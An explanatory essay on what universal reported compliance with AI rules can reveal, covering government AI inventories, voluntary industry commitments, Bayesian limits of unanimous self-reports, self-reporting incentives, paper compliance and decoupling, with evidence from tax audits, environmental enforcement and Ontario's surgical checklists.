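# What it means when everyone reports compliance with AI rules

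## How a compliance rate is produced

A compliance rate is the share of the people or organisations under a rule who meet it. Overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) seldom observe that share directly. They ask the agencies and companies they oversee, and sometimes every answer is favourable. In *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the California Department of Technology told state legislators that 198 state agencies had answered its survey and that none used a "high-risk automated decision system". State law uses that term for systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's prison system was scoring most inmates on how likely they were to reoffend. In June 2026 the state listed six high-risk systems in use (KPBS, *California admits using high-risk AI*, 2026).

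The zero alone was not enough to tell whether California's agencies kept such systems out of important decisions or the survey failed to find them. *Reported compliance* is the share of those under a rule who say, or whose records show, that they meet it. *Actual compliance* is the share whose conduct meets it, whatever they report. *Universal reported compliance* means that all or nearly all report that they comply or that they have nothing to declare.

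### From rule to rate

Producing a published compliance rate takes up to five steps. Someone writes a rule, someone decides what and whom it covers, those it covers report whether they complied, someone may check the reports, and someone calculates the share counted as compliant.

The people who write a rule decide what it requires and define who must comply. California's legislators, for example, exempted the courts, local governments and school districts from the reporting law, as CalMatters noted. Someone must then make the *scope decision*, which is whether the rule covers a particular system, and often it is made by the organisations being overseen. In California, each agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, interprets the definition. The California Department of Technology's later *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) named six agencies that first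 declared a high-risk system, then reconsidered and withdrew the declaration.

What people then report depends on what they know and what they risk by answering honestly. The *candour rate* is the probability that someone who has a violation, or a system the rule covers, reports it. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie argue in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (2021) that businesses do report violations to regulators but are unlikely to report particularly serious ones, for fear of liability. Researchers call the offences missing from official data the "dark figure". Van Rooij and Rorie also observe that some companies record training sessions and safety spending more reliably than misconduct, so a regulator can have plenty of data about effort but little about conduct. This matters more as regulators rely more on such data. Wingerde and Bisschop,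 in a book chapter that Parker (2022) summarises in *Book Review*, describe public authorities as increasingly dependent on private actors' information to assess compliance.

An overseer may then compare the reports with other evidence. An *independent check* is evidence about conduct that does not depend on the word of those under oversight, such as an unannounced inspection or a test of the system itself. Many checks are not independent in this sense. For the 2026 inventory, California's technology department interviewed the agencies that had declared a high-risk system, to clarify and confirm their answers. Such interviews can remove a system that an agency declared by mistake, but they give the department no way to discover one that an agency failed to declare, although agencies could add a system late on their own initiative. Inspections can also mislead, since van Rooij and Rorie mention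 businesses that tidy up for the inspector, who then sees them on an unusual day.

Computing a compliance rate involves choices. California's first survey went to 204 agencies and six did not reply, among them the Secretary of State and two campuses of the state university. Somebody has to decide whether to count a missing reply as compliance, count it as a violation or leave it out. The rate also depends on the period it covers. Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked many people to guess the rate of serious noncompliance with environmental rules, and the most common answer was 5 to 10 percent. According to a post on the law blog Notice & Comment, Giles found that as many as 75 percent of major US water polluters violate their legal requirements at some point in a year. The two numbers measure different things. A plant that breaks one limit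 in March and meets every limit for the other eleven months counts as a violator over the year, even if the breach was not serious.

A compliance rate can also be assumed, without any reports. In *Constructing Environmental Compliance*, Ho and Honigsberg write that the EPA tells the analysts who weigh the costs and benefits of its rules to assume that everyone will obey them. When the agency instead inspected a random sample of ethylene oxide manufacturers, it found nearly half in violation of the Clean Air Act. That finding is about fifteen years old, and part of Ho and Honigsberg's complaint is that the agency samples at random so rarely that nobody has good recent figures.

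In an invented example, twenty agencies must run yearly error tests on any software they use to help decide benefit claims. Ten of them use such software, and four of those ten test it, so actual compliance is 40%. Each row of the table changes one step to show how much that step can affect the reported rate, while the agencies' conduct stays the same.

| Step | What changes | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
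| Writing the rule | The duty becomes "have a written testing policy", and all ten already have one | 10 of 10 |
| Deciding scope | The six that do not test decide that their software only advises staff, so the rule does not apply to them | 4 of 4 |
| Reporting | The six answer "yes", some knowingly and some because nobody asked the technical staff | 10 of 10 |
| Checking | The overseer counts only the violations its inspectors find, and the inspectors read policies without asking for test results | 10 of 10 |
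| Computing the share | The six leave the question blank, and the overseer divides by the answers received | 4 of 4 |

Every row ends at 100%, but some of those figures are more misleading than others. Under the weaker rule, all ten agencies do comply, but the problem is that the rule now requires less. With the changed scope decision, the figure is accurate only if "only advises staff" is a fair reading of the rule. In the reporting row, the figure is false. Publishing the numbers behind the percentage helps readers somewhat, because someone who sees "4 of 4" instead of just "100%" may ask what happened to the other sixteen agencies. The overseer could also raise the true figure from 40% to 70% (14 of 20) by counting the ten agencies without any software as compliant, even if nobody stretched a definition or filed a false report.

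### Three forms of universal result

In the simplest case of universal compliance, everyone has something to do and everyone reports having done it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines. A year later, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due that year, more than one hundred in all, on schedule. Because the tasks are listed, an outsider can at least ask for evidence on each one.

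California's zero was a nil return, in which nobody declares a problem or a system that the rule covers. Sometimes nearly everyone declares nothing. In New York State's first AI use case inventory, a list of the state's AI systems compiled from agencies' own reports, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had entries for AI that could directly affect the public. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) identified several prominent programmes that were missing. Nobody computes a compliance rate from a nil return, but readers infer one when they take an empty entry to mean that there was nothing to enter. Declaring nothing is also the least work, because a California agency had to describe the personal data a system used and the steps taken against discrimination only if it declared that system high-risk.

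The remaining form is the universal signature, where every organisation in a group signs a pledge or publishes a document. Fifteen leading US companies had made voluntary AI commitments to the White House by the end of 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for evaluating and managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In February 2026, leading developers endorsed two more voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

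Signature rates are 100% almost by definition, because the group consists of those who chose to sign. The rate drops when it counts something harder, such as publishing a policy. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published policies from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, so 60% had published the kind of policy they had promised. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The list doesn't show how many of the twelve follow their policies.

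Legislation can have the same limit. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the state's law on the most advanced AI models gets developers to disclose what they intend to do, but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The analysis scores the law against principles its author selected, and other principles might produce a better score, but a stated intention would still be different from verified conduct.

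In AI oversight, nil returns (reports that there is nothing to declare) and pledges signed by everyone are more common than a literal 100% compliance rate. Much of that oversight still consists of inventories and voluntary pledges, and few overseers yet give a known group a defined duty and count who has met it.

### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Even if the reports are true and everyone complies, the rule may not be the reason. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) separates three ideas that people often confuse. *Compliance* is conformity between behaviour and a rule. *Implementation* is putting a commitment into practice by passing legislation, writing regulations, creating institutions and enforcing rules. *Effectiveness* is the degree to which a rule brings about the changes in behaviour that its makers wanted. Raustiala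 prefers this definition of effectiveness to a more demanding one, such as solving the underlying problem, because so many other causes affect whether a problem gets solved that nobody can reliably separate them.

A state can comply with a treaty without doing anything to implement it, and without the treaty changing its behavior. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, output fell and so did pollution, which brought those states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to carry out. Raustiala expected violations to return once the economies recovered. Other rules match what people already do. Many states bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were not building nuclear weapons anyway, and for most of their history the whaling treaties had quotas close to what the industry wanted to catch.

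A rule can also have an effect when compliance with it is low. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air-quality standards, yet its days above the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Most drivers break speed limits, but the limits still seem to slow some of them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% within months. Most residents drove much as before, so the old limit had probably had little effect on most drivers but a large effect on a few.

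To find out whether a rule caused compliance, one has to estimate what people would have done without it. Raustiala recommends reasoning through that alternative or, better, finding a natural experiment like Montana's. In the invented example, four agencies test their software. Compliance is 40% whether the rule prompted all four to start or they had all been testing for years before it, but in the second case the rule's effectiveness is zero. A fifth agency might appoint a testing officer and buy the tools but never run a test. It would have implemented the rule without complying, which is an example of *decoupling*, a gap between formal policy and daily practice.

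Raustiala writes mainly about treaties, where governments negotiate the rules that will bind them and can set a standard they already meet. He holds that the analysis applies, with minor variations, to any legal rule. AI companies that sign voluntary commitments are in much the same position as those governments, and some AI statutes may resemble such commitments more than they appear to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

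Raustiala's definition of compliance assumes that the rule's meaning is already settled. Parker and Nielsen, in *Compliance*, call this approach "objectivist" and contrast it with an "interpretivist" one, in which a rule's meaning changes as the people under it interpret and negotiate it in daily work. The difference hardly matters for a speed limit, but it matters a lot for a phrase like "similarly significant effect", because there is no fixed standard to compare conduct with until somebody settles what the phrase covers. An agency that reads it narrowly may be evading the rule, or may sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

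### What can lie behind a universal result

A universal result has six main explanations, and several can hold at once.

- The organisations do comply, and their reports are true.
- Some reports are false or careless, because honesty would have cost something or because the person answering did not know.
- The organisations have produced the documents a rule requires without the practice those documents should record, which is *paper compliance*.
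- The systems or organisations most likely to fall short have dropped out of the count, through a narrow definition, an exemption or a scope decision.
- The overseer's checks were too weak to find the violations that exist.
- The rule has little *depth*, meaning that it hardly requires anyone to depart from what they would have done without it.

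## What unanimous self-reports can and cannot tell an overseer

Suppose an overseer asks 200 agencies whether they comply with a rule, and all 200 say yes. The replies can't help the overseer find individual violators. They are some evidence of how common violations are, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often violators admit to violations, which the overseer usually doesn't know.

### Identical reports cannot single out violators

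In information theory, the *entropy* of a set of answers measures how varied they are, which limits how much a reader can learn from them. If a share fᵢ of respondents gives answer i, the entropy is H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ, in bits. When 180 agencies report compliance and 20 admit a violation, the entropy is about 0.47 bits per agency. When all 200 give the same answer, the only share is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so H = 0.

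The entropy of the answers limits how much they can reveal about anything else. If V is the true status (violator or complier) of a randomly chosen agency and R is its report, the information that R gives about V can't exceed the entropy of R, or I(V;R) ≤ H(R). When every agency gives the same report, H(R) is zero, so an agency's report adds nothing to what the overseer already knew about that agency. An overseer who can make ten inspections can't use the replies to decide which agencies to visit first, but might use other evidence, such as the agencies' size or past record.

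When all 200 agencies report compliance, an overseer cannot use their answers to pick out violators, whether or not the agencies are honest. If all of them comply, there are no violators to find, and if thirty are lying, their answers look the same as the rest. Varied answers would not necessarily help either. If each agency answered by tossing a coin, the answers would have the maximum entropy of one bit each but would be unrelated to the agencies' conduct.

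### What unanimity says about the group

The overseer didn't know in advance that the replies would all agree, so their agreement is new information. How much that information should change the overseer's mind depends on how likely the agreement was under different assumptions about the group.

Let p be the share of members in violation, d the candour rate and N the number of members. Assume for now that compliers never declare a violation by mistake, and that each member's conduct and answer are independent of everyone else's. A member then reports a violation only if it is in violation and admits it, which happens with probability pd. It reports compliance with probability 1 − pd, and all N members do so with probability (1 − pd)^N.

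The table applies this to three imaginary groups of 200. The last column assumes that the overseer considered the three equally likely beforehand.

| Group | p | d | Chance that all 200 report compliance | Probability of this group after a unanimous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (few violations, full candour) | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Silent (common violations, little candour) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 40% |
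| Open (common violations, full candour) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00004 | nearly 0% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. With equal starting probabilities, each group's probability is its chance of unanimity divided by the sum of all three chances, so the clean group gets 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.61 + 0.00004), or about 60%. Unanimity rules out the open group, where ten of the 200 members would typically be in violation and all ten would admit it. It hardly separates the clean group from the silent one, because the clean group was only about 1.5 times as likely to produce it. An overseer who had thought the silent group four times as likely as the clean one would still give the silent group a probability of about 73%.

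In the silent group, the probability that a member reporting compliance is in violation is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). This is 4.8%, compared with 5% before anyone asked. At that rate, nine or ten of the 200 would be violators.

A unanimous result is more informative when the group is larger. With 1,000 members, the clean group would be about seven times as likely as the silent one to give a unanimous result. With only twenty, even the open group reports full compliance more than a third of the time, so unanimous reports of compliance from twenty companies rule out much less than the same reports from 200 agencies.

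The violation rate at which unanimity becomes surprising depends on how candid violators are. If every violator admitted breaking the rules, a group of 200 with more than about 1.5% violators would unanimously report compliance less than one time in twenty. If each violator had a 5% chance of admitting it, the same threshold would be about 30%. If that chance were only 1%, all 200 members could be in violation and there would still be a 13% chance that every one of them reported compliance.

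A larger group does not solve a deeper problem, which is that p and d enter the formula only as a product. The silent group has pd = 0.0025, and so does a group in which 0.25 percent are in violation and all of them admit it. Two such groups of the same size are equally likely to report unanimous compliance, although the silent group has twenty times as many violators.

Crime figures pose the same difficulty. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) studied the yearly numbers of reported assaults that US colleges must publish. Of 11,369 yearly records from 2014 to 2019, 42% showed no assaults, and 22% of the colleges had none in all six years. Small student numbers don't fully explain this, since some colleges with as many as 36,000 students recorded zero. A college with few assaults and a high reporting rate can have the same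 count as one with many assaults and a low reporting rate, so Bradshaw and Blei had to use outside information from a national crime survey to separate the two.

A rise in reported violations does not necessarily mean that conduct has worsened. Reported assaults grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018 while the student population stayed about the same, and Bradshaw and Blei's estimates suggest that reporting rates rose overall during that period. Likewise, if an AI overseer's survey goes from no declared violations one year to fifteen the next, reporting might have improved while conduct stayed the same.

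Epidemiologists use almost the same formula to decide whether a disease is gone. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method for cattle diseases. Investigators choose a low level of infection, the *design prevalence*, and calculate the probability that every test would be negative if the disease were present at that level. If that probability is low enough, they treat the herd or country as free of infection. Negative results therefore never rule out an infection rarer than the chosen level.

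Nigeria's experience with polio shows how much the meaning of finding no cases depends on the chance of detection. From July 2014 the country went 23 months without detecting wild poliovirus. One modelling study, using data up to March 2015, estimated an 84% probability of elimination and concluded that, if the virus had survived, a case would almost certainly turn up by the end of 2015. None did, but in July 2016 the virus appeared in four patients and four of their healthy contacts. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies a more detailed model to the same episode. The model breaks detection into steps, such as whether an infection causes paralysis (about one in 200 does), whether a clinic reports the case and whether the laboratory finds the virus, with many of the steps estimated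 district by district. It gives an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus after the 23 months, and 98% by August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped.

The 85% was a reasonable answer even though the virus was still there, because it left a 15% chance that the virus had survived. The earlier study was more likely wrong to be confident that a surviving virus would soon be detected. An overseer who takes a unanimous survey as proof of compliance makes a similar assumption about d, usually without estimating any of the steps between a violation and its appearance in a report.

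### Shared instructions and shared lawyers

The analysis so far has assumed that each member decides on its answer alone. In practice, a ministry may tell its agencies how to read a definition, a trade association may circulate a model reply, or one law firm may advise half an industry. If one lawyer drafted two hundred of the answers, together they give an overseer little more evidence than a single answer would.

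Let c be the probability that some common influence leads every member to report compliance regardless of its conduct. The probability of a unanimous result becomes c + (1 − c)(1 − pd)^N. The next table shows how this affects the three groups, again with equal starting probabilities.

| Chance of a common influence (c) | Clean | Silent | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | about 0.002% |
| 10% | 55% | 39% | 6% |
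| 50% | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The name "open group" is no longer accurate, since its members would admit their violations if left to themselves but may have been influenced. At c = 10%, the open group is again a plausible source of a unanimous report. Adding members no longer solves the problem either. In a group of 10,000 with c at 10%, members reporting independently are so unlikely to all report compliance, in any of the three cases, that the common influence becomes the best explanation of a unanimous result. The three probabilities then return almost to the one third each that the overseer began with.

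Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out a stronger version of this for police line-ups. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time, and they estimated that a witness picks an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also supposed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, which required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, to acquit a defendant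 if every judge voted to condemn.

The comparison between witness testimony and compliance reports is imperfect. Complete agreement among many witnesses suggests that something has gone wrong, because honest witnesses often disagree. But if everyone complies and reports honestly, an overseer should expect unanimous reports.

Unanimous reports of compliance become suspicious if members who comply can still declare violations by mistake. Organisations sometimes declare something and later withdraw it, as six California agencies did. Suppose that all 200 members comply but that each has a 1% chance of declaring a violation in error. The chance that nobody declares one falls to 13%. If the overseer had put the chance of a common influence on the reports at 10%, unanimity should raise it to about 45%. That influence may be harmless, if somebody corrected the mistakes before publication, or somebody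 may have told everyone what to write. A few mistaken declarations would have been some reassurance that members were answering for themselves.

### Why a violator would admit it

The candour rate depends partly on incentives. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard economic model of these incentives. Someone who has committed a harmful act can admit it, pay a fixed penalty r and avoid examination. If they say nothing, the authority examines them with probability q, and an examination always finds the act and leads to a larger penalty s. (The paper uses p for this probability, but p already means the share in violation here.) A person who cares only about the average penalty admits the act if and only if r ≤ qs.

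If the penalty for a discovered violation is $100,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, silence costs a violator $10,000 on average. A violator will then admit the violation if they can settle for $8,000, but not if they would have to pay $25,000. If the chance of discovery drops to 2%, silence costs only $2,000 on average, and the violator will refuse the $8,000 settlement. They will also refuse it if the authority still examines one violator in ten but its inspectors miss half of the violations, because silence then costs $5,000 on average. With no checks, silence costs nothing, so any cost of admission is enough to keep a violator quiet.

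Besides a fine, the penalty for admission can include the extra paperwork that a declaration brings, a delayed project or bad press. Many AI surveys offer nothing to offset these penalties and involve little risk for those who stay silent, so in the model's terms r is above zero and qs is close to zero.

Kaplow and Shavell meant the model mainly as advice on designing enforcement. An authority can set r equal to qs. Violators then expect to pay the same as they would without self-reporting, so the law deters them as much as before, but the authority saves the cost of examining those who come forward. It examines the people who report having done nothing wrong. People who report no harmful act also face the highest chance of examination in the version of the model with several harmful acts of differing severity. When every member reports compliance, all of them are in the group most likely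 to be examined.

Under the model's best scheme, some people still commit the harmful act, because deterring everyone would cost too much, and all of them admit it. An authority that had the incentives right would therefore receive some admissions. If an authority receives none, either there are no violations or, more worryingly, the penalty for admitting a violation (r) exceeds the expected penalty for hiding it (qs) for everyone. When all members face the same penalties and the same risk of discovery, the model predicts that either all violators admit what they did or none do, so a modest change in the penalties or the risk could silence the whole group.

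Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why real violators fail to report when the model suggests they should. The discount for admitting a violation may be too small, and they think it often is. Some people know from their own circumstances that the authority is unlikely to catch them. Others misjudge the risk or don't realise what they have done, like a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

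When violators face different risks of discovery, an offer can draw admissions from some of them rather than all or none. If half the violators in the example face a 10% chance of discovery and the other half 2%, only the first half accept the $8,000 offer, so d is 0.5 and the better-hidden violations go unreported.

Honest error lowers the candour rate, d, further. If k is the probability that the person answering knows about the violation, and a is the probability that someone who knows admits it, then d = ka. With k at 0.6 and a at 0.5, d is 0.3. Better incentives could raise a to 1, but d would still be only 0.6. For example, suppose a city department's case-management software gained a scoring feature in last year's update. The official who fills in the survey may never have heard of the feature, in which case no penalty for lying will lead them to report it.

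If only one violator in twenty knows of its violation, d can't exceed 0.05 even if everyone who knows is honest. Everyone in the first table's silent group could therefore be telling the truth as they understand it. Penalties might help a little by making organisations look harder at what they use. They might also discourage them from looking, since an organisation that must report whatever it knows has some reason not to find out.

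Overseers can also decide how much to audit based on the answers they receive. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal who wants truthful reports and pays for each audit. In one version, the principal fixes in advance how often it will audit each kind of report. In another, it commits to a rule that sets the audit rates based on the overall distribution of reports. An overseer using the second approach could announce that suspiciously uniform answers will lead to more audits. This would raise q specifically when everyone stays silent, but members who comply would face the extra audits too.

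### Evidence from taxpayers and polluters

Tax offers some of the best evidence on how people report when the authority can or can't check their word. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The researchers used the first year's audits to compare what people had reported with what they should have reported.

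Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. Someone who saw only the overall rate might have concluded that Danes are honest about tax, and missed that they were much less honest about income that nobody else reported.

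In the incentive model, third-party reports bring q close to 1 for the income they cover. The randomised part of the experiment supports this. Past audits and threatening letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion left to remove. The comparison between the two types of income is weaker evidence, because people weren't assigned to them at random. People who run their own business have more self-reported income, and they may differ from employees in other ways. Auditors also can't trace every cash payment, so the true gap in evasion is probably larger than the measured one.

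Firms under environmental law behave somewhat similarly. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, ran a small randomised experiment in Norway and found that on-site audits detected more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves. Telle reads the difference as evasion. Some of it could equally be honest error, since a trained inspector may notice things a firm's own staff overlook. The distinction matters for raising d, though not for measuring it.

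Telle also found no effect on compliance from announcing more frequent audits, but undergoing an audit substantially improved a firm's later compliance. The Danish letters did work, so threats may change what a taxpayer writes on a form more easily than how a factory operates. An effect of the announcements could also have gone undetected because the experiment was so small.

Economists call high compliance under apparently weak enforcement the Harrington paradox. Norwegian data seemed to fit it at first. Inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet serious violations looked rare. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, argue that the paradox disappears when violations are separated by severity. Minor violations were common and enforcement against them was lax, while serious violations were rarer and firms that committed them faced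 a credible threat of punishment. A single compliance rate hid both patterns. The case also shows that deterrence can work even when fines are rare, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out.

None of this gives a candour rate for a government agency that reports on its own AI systems and faces no fine for a false answer. Danish taxpayers could keep money by under-reporting and lose money if an auditor caught them. The only personal gain for an official who leaves a system out of an inventory is usually less work and perhaps less embarrassment. The incentive model can't be applied to officials just by setting the fine to zero, which would make it predict silence whenever admission has any downside. Officials may worry about a critical audit report, a hostile legislative hearing or their own careers, and many presumably want to answer correctly. The tax experiment didn't measure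 how strong any of these motives are.

Public bodies' record of breaking the law gives some reason for concern. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) found that public organisations violated the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act significantly more often than private ones, and were less likely to be penalised when they did. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), the pattern held for power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro argue that agencies face different compliance costs, have more reason than firms to fight a rule through political channels, and may be less deterred by the usual penalties. However, their study measures how often organisations break the law, and an agency that breaks it more often may be no less frank about doing so.

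Other work suggests the opposite. In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson studied water pollution from publicly owned treatment works. Their results imply that forces outside managers' control cause some violations. They also suggest that non-financial and institutional pressures may make public managers respond more strongly to enforcement than private managers do. If so, an inspection or published criticism could deter an agency the way a fine deters a firm.

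It would therefore be a mistake to use the Danish evasion rate, or any other tax figure, as d in a calculation about agencies. The tax finding most likely to apply to agencies is that people report more honestly on facts that somebody else also records than on facts that only they hold. The vendor and the finance office will have records of a software contract, but there may be no record of how a caseworker uses a score. An overseer would have to test whether agencies are also more candid about facts that others record, for instance by checking a random sample of agencies.

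## Completed forms without the practice they record

Documents are easier for an overseer to check than working habits, so many AI rules require documents such as a risk assessment, a testing policy or an audit report. With paper compliance, every organisation can produce these documents and truthfully report that it has done so without changing how anybody works. The incentive model covers this case poorly because it attributes a false report to concealment or ignorance, and here perhaps nobody thinks the report is false.

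### Why organisations keep procedures they don't follow

Sociologists of organisations set out the classic explanation in the 1970s. People share ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel office, a safety department and written procedures. These things make an organisation look responsible to its staff, funders and insurers, and without them it risks a charge of negligence even if its work is good. For example, a building needs no-smoking signs to avoid that charge, whether or not anybody enforces them. Organisations therefore adopt what others expect of them, partly to protect themselves.

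The procedure often fits the work badly. General rules can't anticipate every case, and following them takes time. Managers who dropped the procedure would lose the protection it gives, but enforcing it strictly would slow the work and create a record of every lapse. Many therefore keep the procedure on paper and let professionals do the job as they think best, which is called decoupling. The arrangement lasts because people inside and outside the organisation take one another's good faith for granted. Inspection would call that good faith into question, so managers inspect as little as possible, and outside bodies accept credentials and completed forms at face value.

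If this explanation is right, formal adoption should approach 100% across a field while practice varies widely between organisations. High reported rates would therefore reveal little about the work. The theory doesn't require cynicism, though. Its proposers thought that public commitment to a procedure could lead staff to make things work informally, and that assuming good faith might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

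The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that auditing can itself become a ritual. Auditors can seldom watch the work, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. They check whether a policy exists, whether someone signed each form and whether a manager reviewed the signatures. Organisations learn what auditors check and produce more of it, so the records improve and outsiders gain confidence even if the work stays the same. If Power is right, a documented compliance rate should rise soon after auditing or public reporting begins, and the rise alone can't show that practice improved. An entry in a US federal AI inventory confirming that an agency has completed a risk assessment is a record of this kind.

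Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on US civil rights law, which forbade discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. An employer might write an equal-opportunity policy and appoint someone to run it. If other employers do the same, and regulators or courts come to accept these steps as evidence of compliance, then the employers have largely set the standard they must meet. Nearly all of them will meet it and can honestly say so, because it grew out of what they had already chosen to do. Published bias audits of hiring software could come to be accepted as evidence of compliance in a similar way.

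Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. In *means–ends decoupling*, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the activity does little to achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to follow their policies, and that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential kind. They expect it where people can't easily see whether an activity serves its goal. Organisations still monitor and evaluate such activities, so their internal structures grow more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their main work.

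Means–ends decoupling can go undetected in an honest inspection. Suppose all ten agencies in the earlier invented example run their yearly error tests, but on sample claims much simpler than the real ones. They report 100% compliance, and an inspector who watches the tests confirms that figure, but the software keeps making the same mistakes.

Neither gap has to be planned. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without being intended. An overseer therefore can't infer deceit from the discovery of a gap.

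### Ontario's surgical checklists

Surgical safety checklists allow an unusually good test of these ideas because hospitals report how often they use the checklist, observers can watch operations, and health records show how many patients die.

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team should go through aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and risks such as allergies. Before the first incision, they introduce themselves, confirm the procedure and raise any concerns. Before the patient leaves the theatre, they count the instruments and discuss recovery. In 2009 researchers reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%.

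Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report their use of the checklist publicly from July 2010. For each operation, a coordinator, often a nurse in the theatre, judges whether the team completed the checklist, and the hospital reports the percentage of operations with a completed checklist. Across the province, hospitals reported 92% for April to June 2010 and never less than 98% afterwards. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%.

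Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared patient outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after each adopted a checklist. They used one three-month period ending three months before adoption and another starting three months after, which together included more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of death in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in its death rate, while complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three.

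The checklist may still have had a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That range excludes a benefit as large as the 43% reduction in deaths found across three earlier studies.

The compliance figures and the death rates also cover somewhat different months. Hospitals adopted the checklist between June 2008 and September 2010, so for the earliest adopters the follow-up period ended well before public reporting began. For the 37 hospitals that started in April 2010, the follow-up period ran roughly from July to September, when Ontario's hospitals were reporting at least 98% compliance.

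### Leape's objection and the researchers' answer

Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, argued in an editorial accompanying the study that complications fall when staff perform the actions on a checklist, and that ticking the boxes alone does nothing. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his claim that "gaming is universal" and that whoever documents a required checklist will make sure every box is ticked. Leape thought Ontario's hospitals had probably not used the checklist, and that true compliance was "undoubtedly much lower than the reported 98%".

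Part of Leape's evidence was that 83 of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used the WHO version or a standard Canadian one. Leape took this as a sign that teams had never met to adapt the checklist. According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, the editorial also argued that three months was too short for an effect to appear even with full use, and that governments should not mandate a practice before it has become the norm.

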